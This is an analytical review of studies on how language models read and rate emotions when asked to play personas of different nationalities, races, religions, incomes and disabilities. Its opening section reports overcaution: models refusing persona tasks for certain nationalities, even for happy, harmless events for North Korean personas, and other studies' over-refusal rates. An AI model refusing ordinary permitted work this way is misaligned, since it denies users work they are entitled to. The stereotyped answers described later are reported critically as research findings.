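| Afghanistan | 9.4% |
| Ukraine | 6.3% |
| Somalia | 6.2% |
| Switzerland | 5.3% |
| Germany | 5.2% |

Kamruzzaman and colleagues report that the model refused most often when asked to play people from the Asia-Pacific region, at 6.0% against 3.3% to 3.8% elsewhere. The gap comes from North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Afghanistan, which often appear in the news for war or repression. The rate for the other 18 Asia-Pacific countries is 3.9%, about the same as in the rest of the world.

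Many of the events for which the model refused to name an emotion were about family or friends, such as a friend who lied or insulted someone. For North Koreans, it also refused for harmless and happy events, such as getting into a crowded bus or a father coming home after a long illness. The researchers suspect that post-training made the model too cautious about certain nationalities. They found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "sorry." This may have counted a few real answers as refusals, but such errors are very unlikely to explain a rate of 27% for one country.

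Other studies of personas have found similar unevenness. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models wrongly refused 14.7% of prompts on average when given a persona, far more than without one. The rate also depended heavily on the model, with refusals to play a Black person ranging from 0% to 40%. *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the nationality researchers, found more refusals for personas that society regards as less desirable.

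*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) found that models refused to play Adolf Hitler 12.1% of the time on average, the highest rate for any political figure it tested. In another study, Llama 3.2 refused to play an ordinary North Korean more than twice as often, although the two studies used different models and questions.

### Comparing the answers with people's own reports

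Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared the models with people from the 16 countries in their version of ISEAR, again limiting the answers to the seven emotions. The next table gives the countries with the lowest and highest average accuracy across the four models for each emotion.

| Emotion | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | Australia, 0.85 | Zambia, 0.98 |
| Sadness | China, 0.75 | Austria, 0.95 |
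| Fear | China, 0.59 | Austria, 0.82 |
| Guilt | China, 0.47 | Australia, 0.87 |
| Anger | Sweden, 0.33 | Malawi, 0.66 |
| Disgust | Zambia, 0.31 | Spain, 0.70 |
| Shame | Australia and United States, 0.20 | Malawi, 0.65 |

The models did well on joy, the only positive emotion on the list, and on sadness, but much worse on anger, disgust and shame. Malawi has the highest accuracy for two emotions, while Sweden and Australia have some of the lowest figures, so there is no clear divide between Western countries and the rest.

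Accuracy here is the same measure as recall in the gender experiment. A model can raise it by giving an answer more often, so the high figure for shame in Malawi could mean that the models understood Malawian students well, or that they answered "shame" for Malawians very often. Precision would show which is true, but the researchers do not report it. Their second score normally takes precision into account, but nearly all its values match those calculated by assuming perfect precision.

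Another weakness of the comparison is that it pairs each country's events with a persona from that country. If a model does badly on China, the cause could be how it plays a Chinese person or something about the events that Chinese students described. To separate the two, researchers would have to give Chinese events to other personas and other countries' events to the Chinese persona.

### Separating the event from the persona

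Turdubaeva and Lee ran that experiment with 350 events from each of 15 countries, 50 for each emotion. They excluded Norway because it had too few events. They call the country an event came from the "generator" and the persona's country the "interpreter." They gave every event to personas from all 15 countries in each of six models, which produced 472,500 answers. The models all date from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 and Mistral-7B.

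For each model, the results form a grid with 15 rows for the origin of the event and 15 columns for the persona. Accuracy varied mainly from row to row, so the origin of the event affected it more than the persona did. The table gives the lowest and highest row and column averages.

| Model | Range across personas | Range across origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72–75% | 62–80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73–76% | 63–81% |
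| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68–75% | 59–80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66–71% | 58–75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 69–70% | 55–78% |
| Mistral-7B | 62–64% | 46–75% |

Qwen's accuracy varied by about one percentage point with the persona and by 23 points with the event's country of origin. Chinese events were the hardest for every model, including DeepSeek and Qwen, which Chinese companies developed. Zambian events were the second hardest for only three of the six models, although Turdubaeva and Lee name Zambia as the other difficult country. One of those three, GPT-4o, was almost as accurate on Zambian events as on Swedish ones. The second-hardest events came from Spain for Mistral-7B and Qwen, and from Malawi for Claude.

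Kamruzzaman and colleagues also found low accuracy for China and Sweden and high accuracy for Malawi and Austria. The second study found much the same ranking whichever persona the model played, so most of these differences probably come from the events.

Turdubaeva and Lee also expected models to do better when the event and the persona came from the same country, but over all 15 countries the effect nearly disappears. Calculations from the published grids show that a matching persona raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and Claude's by 1.3, the largest gain. Turdubaeva and Lee do report an effect in some cases, most clearly in GPT-4o, which was correct on 67% of Chinese events as a Chinese persona and 62% on average. With Mistral-7B and Qwen, the Chinese persona did slightly worse than average on Chinese events.

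The prompt tells the model to be, say, a person from Zambia and asks what "you" would feel during the event. The model therefore gives the persona's own reaction, although the terms "generator" and "interpreter" suggest that one person expresses an emotion and another judges it. If a Chinese student felt anger and the model attributes joy to a Dutch persona in the same situation, the researchers count an error, even though a Dutch person might feel something different. The experiment shows how closely each persona's imagined reaction matches the original writer's, but it does not directly test how well people from one country read the emotions of people from another.

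### Which emotions the models confused

The models in the second study often mixed up guilt with shame and anger with disgust. They also tended to answer "sadness" for events that people had reported as anger, disgust or shame. Mistral-7B answered "sadness" about 2.4 times as often as people had reported it, and GPT-4o about 1.6 times as often. Claude answered "sadness" about as often as people had reported it (1.03 times), but it answered "shame" too often and "guilt" too rarely.

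Turdubaeva and Lee write that disgust was the hardest emotion overall. But in their results, shame had a lower combined score for precision and recall than disgust in four of the six models.

Part of this confusion exists in the human reports. In *Profiles of Emotion-antecedent Appraisal*, Scherer (1997) used a statistical method to predict each emotion from how the ISEAR respondents had evaluated the event, for example whether it was unfair and who had caused it. The method labeled shame events as guilt (33%) more often than as shame (23%), and disgust events as anger (30%) more often than as disgust (22%). The emotions in each pair arise in similar situations, so a short description often doesn't show which one the person felt.

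Scherer also cites an experiment in which human judges read full descriptions of emotional events and named the right emotion 65% to 70% of the time. Most of the models scored in that range or slightly above it, although they had less information about each event. The comparison is rough because the human judges worked with different events, but an accuracy of about 70% does not mean a model is poor at this task.

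### Why Chinese events were harder

Some of the Chinese events depend on the writer's national point of view, so a different emotion may be reasonable for someone who is not Chinese. One student felt anger when South Korea won more gold medals than China at the Asian Games, and GPT-4o answered "joy" for the other nationalities. It also answered "joy" for a student who felt disgust at seeing girls dressed like Americans. Another student felt shame at a lecture that mentioned the Opium War, and GPT-4o answered "sadness".

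Other cases are more troubling. In one, a student reported anger after being sexually assaulted on a bus while other passengers laughed. GPT-4o answered fear, sadness or shame, depending on the persona. Understanding this event requires no knowledge of China, and anger at the bystanders is easy to understand anywhere.

Turdubaeva and Lee told DeepSeek-V3 where each event came from, but its accuracy on Chinese events stayed at 63%. The averages for other countries moved by about one percentage point at most, though two individual pairings, both with Austrian events, fell by 17 or 18 points for no obvious reason. Either the model could not use the information, or its errors have a cause other than missing context.

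The difficulty may come from how the descriptions were written and translated. According to Scherer, each country had its own research team, which translated the questions into the local language and the students' descriptions into English. For China, a researcher at the University of Oxford collected the data. The descriptions therefore differ between countries in who translated them and how much detail the students gave, as well as in culture. The published Chinese examples are very short, such as failing an exam "because of laziness."

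Cultural distance from the West does not explain the differences in accuracy well on its own. Malawi and Zambia are neighbors, yet GPT-4o was right about 80% of Malawian events and 69% of Zambian ones. It was also right about 69% of Swedish events. The experiment shows that accuracy depends heavily on where an event comes from, but it cannot separate the effect of a country's culture from that of the team that collected its reports.

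### Limits of the ISEAR reports

Both studies treat the ISEAR reports as evidence of how people in each country feel. The University of Geneva dates the survey to the 1990s, but Scherer gives 1984 to 1992, so some of the reports are about 40 years old. The survey covered countries where Scherer had colleagues willing to take part without funding. The 2,921 respondents were students at universities in major cities, with an average age of just under 22, and 43% studied psychology. Scherer warned that such students may be fairly Westernized, which could hide cultural differences that a broader sample would reveal.

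Translation adds further uncertainty because emotion words in different languages do not match exactly in meaning. A student who answered a question about "shame" in Chinese may have had a somewhat different feeling in mind from one who answered in English. Both studies also gave the models only English text, but models sometimes answered in the language of the persona's country, and some explanations in the first study used *tristeza*, the Spanish word for sadness, for Cubans.

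The survey also covers the world unevenly. Of the 16 countries in the version that Kamruzzaman and colleagues used, nine are in the Western group and only one, Bulgaria, is in the Eastern European group. China and India are the only two from the Asia-Pacific region. None of the eight countries in the refusal table is among the 16, so nobody has checked the models' answers for North Koreans or Saudis against what people in those countries report.

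Each student in ISEAR described one event per emotion, so the number of shame events is about the same for China as for Sweden, however often people in either country feel ashamed. ISEAR therefore cannot be used to check whether the models are right to attribute more shame to Asians. This is the most important limit for the question of stereotypes, and it also affected the gender experiment.

### Cultural difference or stereotype

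The main objection to calling these results biased is that emotions differ between cultures. Scherer and Wallbott (1994), in *Evidence for universality and cultural variation of differential emotion response patterning*, found that the seven emotions they studied differ from one another in similar ways across 37 countries. But they also concluded that cultures vary in what triggers emotions and in how people regulate and share them. A model that gave identical answers for every nationality would miss those differences, so different answers for two personas are not necessarily a mistake.

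Kamruzzaman and colleagues accept that the models' answers broadly follow cultural psychology, but they argue that the models overgeneralize by treating each country as if it had a single emotional style. They think a fair model should reflect the variety of reactions within a country. Their main evidence is the explanations about Confucian harmony and Indian family expectations.

The second study's results can be used to test part of this claim. If the differences between personas reflected real cultural knowledge, the Indian persona should come closest to what Indian students reported, and the Swedish persona to what Swedish students reported. Matching the persona to the event helped by little more than one percentage point at best, so switching nationality brought the models hardly any closer to how people in that country said they felt.

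That is evidence against the models having learned much about national differences, but it does not prove that they stereotype. Accuracy was nearly the same for every persona, so the personas did little harm by this measure either. Personas can also give different answers and still be equally accurate. One that answers "shame" more often will get more shame events right and more guilt events wrong, so its total accuracy may not change. Turdubaeva and Lee report a higher share of shame answers for Chinese personas, which agrees with the regional pattern in the first study.

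The models' cultural reasoning is also easiest to check for shame. They often justified attributing shame by saying that people in collectivist societies, which put the group before the individual, worry about dishonoring their families. Psychologists have made similar arguments, and Turdubaeva and Lee use them to explain why the models confuse shame and guilt. But Young and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research in *A multidimensional approach to the relationship between individualism-collectivism and guilt and shame* and found no consistent link between collectivism and either emotion.

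They then studied 1,466 people in the United States, India, China, Iran and Spain. Cultural orientation was more closely related to how people act after doing wrong, such as making amends or withdrawing, than to how they judge themselves or their actions. A model that attributes shame to a Chinese person because the Chinese are collectivist therefore repeats a popular theory with weak support.

The claim about variety within countries remains untested. ISEAR has only one person's reaction to each event, so it doesn't show how much two people from China would differ in the same situation. Neither team measured how much a model's answers vary for a single nationality and event, and Turdubaeva and Lee used a setting that removes most of that variation. A direct test would be to ask many people in each country about the same events, then compare how much their answers vary with how much a model's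 do.

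## Race, class and disability: a test with 135 emotion words

The nationality studies scored models on seven emotions, which is too few to show whether a model draws finer distinctions for some groups than for others. A model that answered "sadness" for grief, loneliness and homesickness would lose no points on such a test. Okawa and colleagues used 135 emotion words instead. They published the study in 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Their main model, the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, already appears in a 2024 workshop version of the study, *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Representations in Large Language Models*.

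The team mainly wanted to know whether models organize emotions the way people do. They developed a method to study this, and the experiment on social groups builds on it.

### From word probabilities to a tree of emotions

The 135 words come from a list that psychologists compiled in the 1980s and sorted into six broad categories: love (16 words), joy (33), surprise (3), anger (29), sadness (37) and fear (17).

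A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word before it produces one. Okawa and colleagues had GPT-4o write 5,000 sentences expressing varied emotions, added "The emotion in this sentence is" to the end of each, and recorded the probability that a Llama model gave to each of the 135 words as the next word.

The results form a table, Y, with one row per sentence and one column per emotion word. From this table the researchers calculated what they call the matching matrix, C = YᵀY, which has one entry for every pair of words. They multiplied the two words' probabilities within each sentence and added up the products, so an entry is high when both words are probable in the same sentences.

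Okawa and colleagues explain the next step with "optimism" and "joy." Suppose there were only three sentences and three emotion words, with these invented probabilities:

| Sentence | Joy | Optimism | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was sure the new job would work out. | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| He laughed all through his birthday party. | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The brakes failed on the hill. | 0 | 0 | 1 |

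The entry for optimism and joy is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0 = 0.29. Optimism's entries with all three words, including itself, add up to 0.50, and joy's add up to 1.40. Optimism becomes a "child" of joy, meaning a more specific form of it, if two conditions hold:

- The shared entry divided by optimism's total must exceed a chosen threshold. Here it is 0.29 / 0.50 = 0.58, well above the 0.3 that the researchers used for their personas. This fraction estimates how likely joy is to fit a sentence that optimism fits.
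- The same entry divided by joy's total must be smaller than that. Here it is 0.29 / 1.40 = 0.21. Joy usually fits when optimism does, but optimism often doesn't fit when joy does, so joy is the more general emotion.

Both fractions have the same numerator, so the second condition holds whenever joy has the larger total, roughly when the model gives "joy" more probability overall. The method therefore treats the more common word as the more general one. This is usually sensible, but a word that a model overuses can become the parent of emotions that are not forms of it.

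Linking all the parents and children produces a tree. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had no meaningful tree, while the trees of the three Llama models grew deeper with model size. Related emotions tended to share a parent. Agreement with the psychologists' categories was highest for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, with a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.51 for the largest model and 0.38 for the 8-billion one. The method also gave sensible trees for Reddit comments that people had labeled with emotions, so the result does not depend on GPT-4o's sentences.

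### Accuracy with and without a persona

For the persona experiment, GPT-4o wrote 20 paragraph-long scenarios for each of the 135 emotions, 2,700 in total, without using the emotion word itself. The researchers followed each scenario with a phrase such as "As a Black person, I think the emotion involved in this situation is" and looked at the next word Llama 405B predicted. The personas varied in gender, race, religion, income, education, age, mental health and physical ability.

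With no persona, the model found the exact word 15.2% of the time and the right one of the six categories 87.1% of the time. The 15.2% is better than it looks, because random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time and many of the words are near-synonyms, such as "glee" and "delight." *Universal Development of Emotion Categories in Natural Language* (Hupka, Lenton and Hutchison, 1999) builds on earlier research that sorted English emotion words into 25 groups of synonyms. A model that always found the right group but picked a word from it at random would be correct on average on 25 of 135 words, or 18.5%.

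The model was less accurate over the six categories when it answered as a woman, a Black person, or someone with a low income or little education than when it answered as a man, a White person, or someone with a high income or an advanced education. It was least accurate when it answered as a low-income Black woman. The next table gives the published figures for anger and fear, which seem to be the share of the model's "anger" and "fear" answers that were right.

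| Persona | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| High-income White man | 80.7% | 57.2% |
| Low-income White woman | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Low-income Black man | 76.2% | 53.0% |
| Low-income Black woman | 75.3% | 46.2% |
| High-income Black woman | – | 56.5% |

When answering as a Black person, the model more often labeled sad scenarios as angry, which lowered its score on anger by about five percentage points. Income made a larger difference to its score on fear. Changing the persona from a low-income Black woman to a high-income one raised that score by ten points, almost to the level of the high-income White man.

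The drop was steepest for surprise. Accuracy was 41.7% without a persona, 17.2% when the persona was a woman and 6.7% when it was a Black person. However, the list has only three words for surprise and so about 60 scenarios, which means 6.7% is about four correct answers. In a research note on its website, Physics of AI, the team reports 70% accuracy on surprise without a persona, which is hard to reconcile with the 41.7% above.

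Part of the drop may also come from the prompt, because the version without a persona also used a shorter phrase, "The emotion in this sentence is." Comparisons between two personas, such as a Black and a White person, avoid this problem because the rest of the phrase stays the same. They may still depend on how the persona is worded. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) lists nine common ways of wording a persona and cites earlier work in which the wording changed results significantly.

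An error in this experiment means that Llama's answer differed from the emotion the researchers had told GPT-4o to depict. In ISEAR, a real person had at least reported the emotion. Here, a Black persona's lower accuracy means that its answers matched another language model's depictions of emotions less often.

### Shame, guilt and frustration

The model's errors were unevenly distributed over the 135 words. Answering as an Asian person, the model labeled many scenarios about anger, fear and sadness as shame, which some models in the nationality experiment also linked with Asia-Pacific countries. As a Hindu, it labeled many negative emotions as guilt. As a physically disabled person, it answered "frustration" for 26.5% of all scenarios.

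That is about 715 answers, although GPT-4o had written only 20 scenarios about frustration. The whole anger category, which includes frustration and similar emotions such as annoyance, has 580 scenarios, so at least 135 of the answers were for scenarios about other emotions, such as sadness, fear or joy.

The team also compared personas in pairs. For each pair, the table shows how many of the 2,700 scenarios got different answers and which words each persona used more often than the other.

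| Personas compared | Different answers | More often from the first | More often from the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, woman | 419 | – | Jealousy |
| Asian, American | 531 | Shame | Embarrassment |
| Able-bodied, disabled | 744 | Excitement, anxiety | Hope, frustration, loneliness |
| High income, low income | 707 | Excitement | Happiness, hope, frustration |
| Highly educated, less educated | 400 | Grief, disappointment, anxiety | Happiness |
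| Age 30, age 10 | 759 | Frustration | Happiness, excitement |
| Age 70, age 30 | 312 | Loneliness | Excitement, frustration |

For every pair, the model gave the same answer in more than 70% of the scenarios. Adding a disability changed about as many answers as changing the person's age from 30 to ten. "Frustration" also appears for low-income people and for 30-year-olds, which suggests that the model uses the word often in general. If so, some of the 26.5% reflects that general tendency rather than the disability label.

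The researchers attribute the shame answers to Confucian culture's emphasis on shame. But "Asian" covers many people with no connection to Confucianism, including most of the world's Hindus, for whom the same model tended to answer guilt. An Indian Hindu fits both labels, so the model's answer for that person would depend on which label the prompt used. The table's pair of personas is also uneven, because it compares an Asian person with an American, and millions of people are both.

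### The persona as reader

The persona in these prompts is interpreting someone else's emotions, so the 26.5% figure reflects how the model portrays disabled people's interpretations of others. It does not show that the model portrays disabled people as frustrated themselves.

In a summary for general readers, Okawa and colleagues describe some personas as "more likely to have emotions misread," and their research note says that models did worse at identifying emotions expressed by women and disabled people. The experiment tested neither claim, because it never told the model which group the person in the scene belonged to.

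The model may separate the two roles less clearly than the test's design does. GPT-4o also wrote some stories in the first person. If a story begins with "I" and ends with "As a woman, I think," a reader would naturally take both to be the same woman. A simpler possibility is that the word "disabled" makes "frustration" more probable nearby, whoever is supposed to feel it.

A newer experiment on race gives some support to that idea, because it put the racial label on the person who has the emotion. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) told four small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to pretend to be someone such as a 25-year-old Black man. The models rated the persona's reaction to 600 news headlines on six scales, such as calm, neutral or angry. Each headline appeared both alone and with a label saying that fact-checkers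 had confirmed it as true or false.

In 82 of the 84 statistically significant differences between Black and White personas, the models gave the Black persona the more negative reaction. Some of the widest gaps were for anger. The gap was about as large for headlines unrelated to race, immigration or policing, so it can't be explained only by Black personas worrying more about news that affects Black people. AlDahoul and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence of how real groups react.

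Models have linked Black personas with anger both when the persona read about someone else's emotion and when it gave its own reaction. The models and tasks differ too much to compare the results directly, but the agreement makes it more likely that models generally associate the label "Black" with anger.

### The comparison with 60 people

Okawa and colleagues then asked whether real members of these groups read emotions the same way the personas did. They recruited 60 people online and used one scenario for each of the 135 words. Participants chose which of the six broad emotions best fitted the scenario.

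Two of the model's errors also appeared among the participants. Black participants, like the Black persona, tended to read fear as anger, and women, like the female persona, tended to read anger as fear. Both tendencies were stronger in the participants than in the model. More educated participants were also more accurate, as were more educated personas.

The result for gender went the other way. Women were more accurate than men, but the model was more accurate when it answered as a man than as a woman. The model's gender gap therefore can't be explained by it having learned how women read emotions.

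The model's results on race match the human participants' results less closely than the researchers suggest. The model did better when answering as a White person than as a Black person, but White and Black participants both did worse than Hispanic and Asian participants.

The comparison also leaves out the most striking results, because shame, guilt and frustration were not among the six choices given to participants. Nobody has yet checked whether Asian, Hindu or physically disabled readers see these emotions as often as the model predicts. With only 60 people divided among these groups, the study is better for identifying patterns to test in a larger study than for confirming that the model learned them from human behavior.

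### Whether lost distinctions deny complexity

Emotional granularity is psychologists' term for the ability to tell similar emotions apart, which normally grows as children become adults. Okawa and colleagues compare this growth to the deeper trees of larger models. By the same comparison, a persona with a small tree resembles a less mature mind. The persona with autism had the smallest tree. The research note presents this as consistent with findings in psychology but cites none.

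The answers for education fit this interpretation best. The highly educated persona more often named grief, disappointment and anxiety, while the less educated one more often named plain happiness. Describing real people this way would portray less educated people as simpler, even without attributing anything unpleasant to them.

The shame and guilt answers are harder to interpret as a denial of complexity, because both are secondary emotions. When the model answers shame instead of anger for an Asian reader, it replaces a primary emotion with a secondary one. The emotions attributed to the reader become less varied, as they did for the Buddhist personas when models kept answering "compassion."

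The trees are also an imperfect measure of variety. Across 26 personas, accuracy rose with the total path length of the tree, a measure of its size and depth (correlation 0.84). But if the model overuses a few words for a persona, those words can become the parents of many others and flatten the tree, and the overuse also produces errors. The correlation may therefore reflect overused words more than a poorer grasp of emotion. Counting how many different words the model uses for each persona on the same scenarios, and how evenly it uses them, would measure variety more directly.

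Research on disability suggests that a portrayal can be narrow in more than one way. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral write social media posts as people with various disabilities, and compared them with 1,250 Reddit posts by people who described themselves as disabled. Software that scores the tone of text rated between 96% and 99.7% of each model's posts as positive, but rated 53% of the Reddit posts as negative. GPT-4o mini's posts showed no signs of depression even when it was writing as someone with depression.

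Part of the gap comes from the setting. The prompts asked the models to introduce themselves, while people often go to a forum because something is wrong, and one of the six forums was about depression. Still, the models favored "grateful," "proud" and "joy," and also used "frustration" more than the Reddit users did, while the users more often wrote that they were tired, worried, angry, guilty or afraid. In Okawa and colleagues' experiment, the disabled persona also gained both "frustration" and "hope." So different models, given different tasks, associated disability with struggle and uplift, and Bombieri and colleagues' comparison shows how much of what disabled people write about is missing from that pattern.

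## Emotion intensity: own group against other groups

Hou and colleagues gave a group to both the perceiver and the experiencer, unlike the experiments described so far. All four models they tested usually rated emotions as stronger when the two people shared a group, but the gap was large in only one model.

### How the experiment worked

The events come from crowd-enVENT, an English collection that follows ISEAR's approach. Participants completed the sentence "I felt ... when ..." for a given emotion. Hou and colleagues used 6,050 of these events, covering anger, disgust, fear, guilt, sadness, shame, boredom, joy, pride, trust, relief and surprise. Guilt and shame have 275 events each, and the other ten emotions have 550 each.

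The identities cover 21 nationalities, five religions and four racial or ethnic groups. The researchers used 18 terms for the four racial or ethnic groups because terms like "a Black person" and "an African American" may carry different associations. They also included "a person," with no stated group, as a reference.

Each prompt named the two groups and the emotion, and the model rated the emotion's strength from 0 to 100. It did this for every event and every pairing of perceiver and experiencer within a category.

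The researchers also tested six variations of the prompt. Three told the model more firmly to stay in its role, one used a scale from 0 to 10, one added the emotion to the event's text, and one retold the event in the third person. Including the default prompt, there were seven settings and about 37 million ratings per model. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-7B, and Qwen 2 (7 billion parameters), so the results describe fairly small, open models from 2024.

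### The empathy gap score

The researchers defined an empathy gap score, δ, to summarize the ratings. It is the average standardized rating for pairs from the same group minus the average for pairs from different groups. The next table shows invented average ratings for three groups.

| Perceiver | Experiencer from A | Experiencer from B | Experiencer from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 69 | 60 | 54 |
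| From B | 55 | 69 | 55 |
| From C | 58 | 54 | 66 |

The calculation has three steps:

- Standardize the ratings by subtracting the mean of the whole table (60) and dividing by its standard deviation (6), a measure of how widely the ratings spread. A rating of 69 becomes 1.5, and one of 54 becomes −1.
- Average the three same-group ratings, which gives 1.33, and the six different-group ratings, which gives −0.67.
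- Subtract the second average from the first: δ = 1.33 − (−0.67) = 2.0.

Same-group ratings are therefore two standard deviations higher than the rest. One standard deviation is 6 points, so the difference is 2.0 × 6 = 12 points, the same as the difference between the original averages of 68 and 56.

General differences between groups do not create a gap by themselves. If every perceiver rated group A's emotions ten points lower, or if perceivers from A rated everyone's emotions ten points lower, the same-group and different-group averages would fall by the same amount. This holds exactly for nationality and religion, but only roughly for race, because some racial groups have more names than others.

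Even if shared group membership made no difference, δ would rarely be exactly zero, so the researchers used a permutation test to find how large it could become by chance. They shuffled the rows and columns of the real table separately, which breaks the match between perceivers and experiencers, then recalculated δ. They repeated this 10,000 times. For example, if the rows above came in the order B, C, A, the calculation would treat 55, 54 and 54 as the same-group ratings, and δ would be −1.4. A real δ is significant if it falls outside the range that contains 95% of the shuffled values.

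The invented table is too small for this test. It allows only six ways of matching perceivers with experiencers, so the highest δ would turn up in about one in six shuffles. With 21 nationalities, the number of possible matchings is enormous.

### One large gap and three small ones

The next table gives δ for the default prompt, with the approximate gap in points on the 100-point scale in brackets.

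| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.73 (27) | 2.40 (29) | 1.97 (37) |
| Qwen 2 | 1.16 (5) | 1.09 (1.5) | 1.26 (3) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 (0.7) | 0.72 (0.5) | 0.46 (0.4) |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.66 (0.8) | 0.33 (0.3) | −0.19 (−0.2) |

All of these scores are significant except the last two for religion. Across the four models, three categories and seven prompt settings, 72 of the 84 scores were significantly positive, eight were not significant, and four were significantly negative. Three of the four negative scores came from the larger Llama, which rated emotions as slightly weaker within a religion than between religions.

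The effect therefore has a quite consistent direction, but its size varies. For the smaller Llama, the ratings on race had a standard deviation of 15.37, so the gap of 1.73 standard deviations is about 27 points, which is very large for a model whose average rating was 49. The other three models gave averages between 71 and 80, and their ratings hardly changed with the labels. Mistral's standard deviation on nationality, for example, was 0.76.

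Dividing by such a small number makes tiny differences look large. If every rating in the invented table were ten times closer to 60, the same-group average would be 60.8 and the different-group average 59.6, but δ would still be 2.0. The score shows how consistently ratings follow group lines, but it is a poor guide to how far apart they are. Qwen's 1.09 on nationality is more than half the smaller Llama's 1.73 on race, but Qwen's score corresponds to a difference of 1.5 points and Llama's to 27.

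The figures in points are approximate, because the published standard deviations also cover pairs that include "a person," while δ excludes them. For the smaller Llama on nationality, one of the stricter personas gives a δ of 3.78, which converts to 74 points. That equals the full range of the model's average ratings, so the conversion must overstate the gap there. The default figure of 29 points for nationality is probably somewhat too high as well.

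Stricter personas widened the gap in all three categories for the smaller Llama and Mistral, but had the opposite effect on the larger Llama's ratings for religion, where δ fell to −1.20. Refusals make some results less reliable. With the two strictest personas, the smaller Llama's refusal rate on race reached 43% and 54%, mostly for certain pairs, such as a Caucasian perceiver with a Black experiencer or a Latino perceiver with a Black experiencer. Hou and colleagues excluded the refused events, which left about half the data for those settings.

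In the gender experiment, the anger gap grew with model size within the Llama 2 family, but here the larger Llama 3.1 model had a far smaller gap than the 8-billion-parameter one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a different mix of training text or different post-training could also explain the difference.

### Low ratings for Asians and for wartime enemies

The researchers looked more closely at the smaller Llama because its gaps were the widest. It rated emotions lowest when the experiencer was Asian and highest when the experiencer was Hispanic, especially "a Latina." Because "Latina" also specifies a woman, Hou and colleagues could not tell whether the high ratings came from ethnicity or from the stereotype that women are emotional. The model gave the highest ratings overall with White personas and the lowest with Black personas.

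The same model generally gave higher ratings for an identical event when one of the two people had no stated group. It therefore rated an unlabeled person's feelings as stronger than those of most labeled people. The gap was smaller for White personas than for others, and Hou and colleagues suggest that the model may default to a White perceiver when no group is stated.

Models without a persona also attribute less intense emotions to Asians. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) gave four other models 300 events from ISEAR and described the writer of each one by age, gender and culture. The models named the writer's emotion, and the researchers used a published word list to convert each answer into intensities for eight basic emotions. All four models' answers were less intense for people from Confucian cultures, a group that includes China and Japan.

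Malik and colleagues found no such pattern in the human survey data they used for comparison, so the models seem to have applied a stereotype of Asian restraint. The size of the effect is unclear, because the text gives a drop of around 0.40 while a summary of one model's results shows a drop of about 0.04 for anger. The models' answers also matched the writer's reported emotion only 12% to 18% of the time.

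Models do not always portray Asian people as restrained. In the headline experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues, models mostly attributed more negative reactions to Asian and Black personas than to White ones. This departure from the restrained portrayal may come from the task, since those models rated the persona's own reaction to news.

Some of the lowest ratings involved nations in conflict. The smaller Llama gave its lowest average for any nationality pair when a Palestinian persona rated an Israeli's emotions. That average was about 11 points out of 100 in the published figures, compared with 44 across all pairs. Ratings were also low when a Ukrainian persona rated a Russian's emotions. The events were ordinary experiences that other people had described, such as job rejections, and were unrelated to either war.

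Buddhist personas were an exception, as their ratings varied little with the experiencer's religion. Hou and colleagues connect this with the emphasis on compassion that appeared in the religion experiment. The nationality ratings also followed broader cultural lines. When the researchers grouped countries by how their personas rated everyone else, the United States, Canada and Britain were near Germany and France, and mostly far from countries in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East.

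### Guilt and pride in the pooled results

Infrahumanization predicts a wider gap between own-group and out-group ratings for secondary emotions such as guilt and pride than for primary ones such as fear. The events cover both kinds, but the published results, including those in the appendix, average all twelve emotions together. Guilt, shame and pride account for 1,100 of the 6,050 events, or 18%, so the averages mostly reflect other emotions. The overall score cannot show whether the smaller Llama rated out-group guilt far lower and out-group fear only slightly lower, or reduced both equally.

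Hou and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers could calculate the gap for each emotion. They would need to compare the gaps in points, because standardizing each emotion separately could make a trivial gap for pride look as large as a substantial one for fear.

### Whether the model is biased or predicting bias

When a model with a Ukrainian persona gives a low rating to a Russian's sadness, it may be because the model associates Russians with weaker or less important feelings, and so underestimates their feelings whatever persona it is given. Or the model may be predicting how a Ukrainian would answer, in which case the rating reflects how it portrays Ukrainians more than how it portrays Russians.

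A positive δ favors prediction because it requires the rating to depend on who is judging as well as on who feels the emotion. If the model only rated some groups' emotions lower regardless of who was judging, those differences would cancel out and δ would stay near zero. The ratings for Palestinians and Israelis also suggest that the model used what it had learned about a particular conflict. In two of the models, the gap widened when the prompt's instruction to adopt the role was firmer. Hou and colleagues write that models "predict" empathy gaps, and they do not believe that models can empathize with anyone.

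Repeating a group's label might itself raise the rating, which would be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Same-group prompts for nationality and religion use the same label twice. For race, the pattern held across different names for the same group, such as "a white person" and "a Caucasian," so exact repetition is an unlikely explanation, although words with similar meanings could have a similar effect. Repetition also cannot explain why one foreign nationality received a much lower rating than another.

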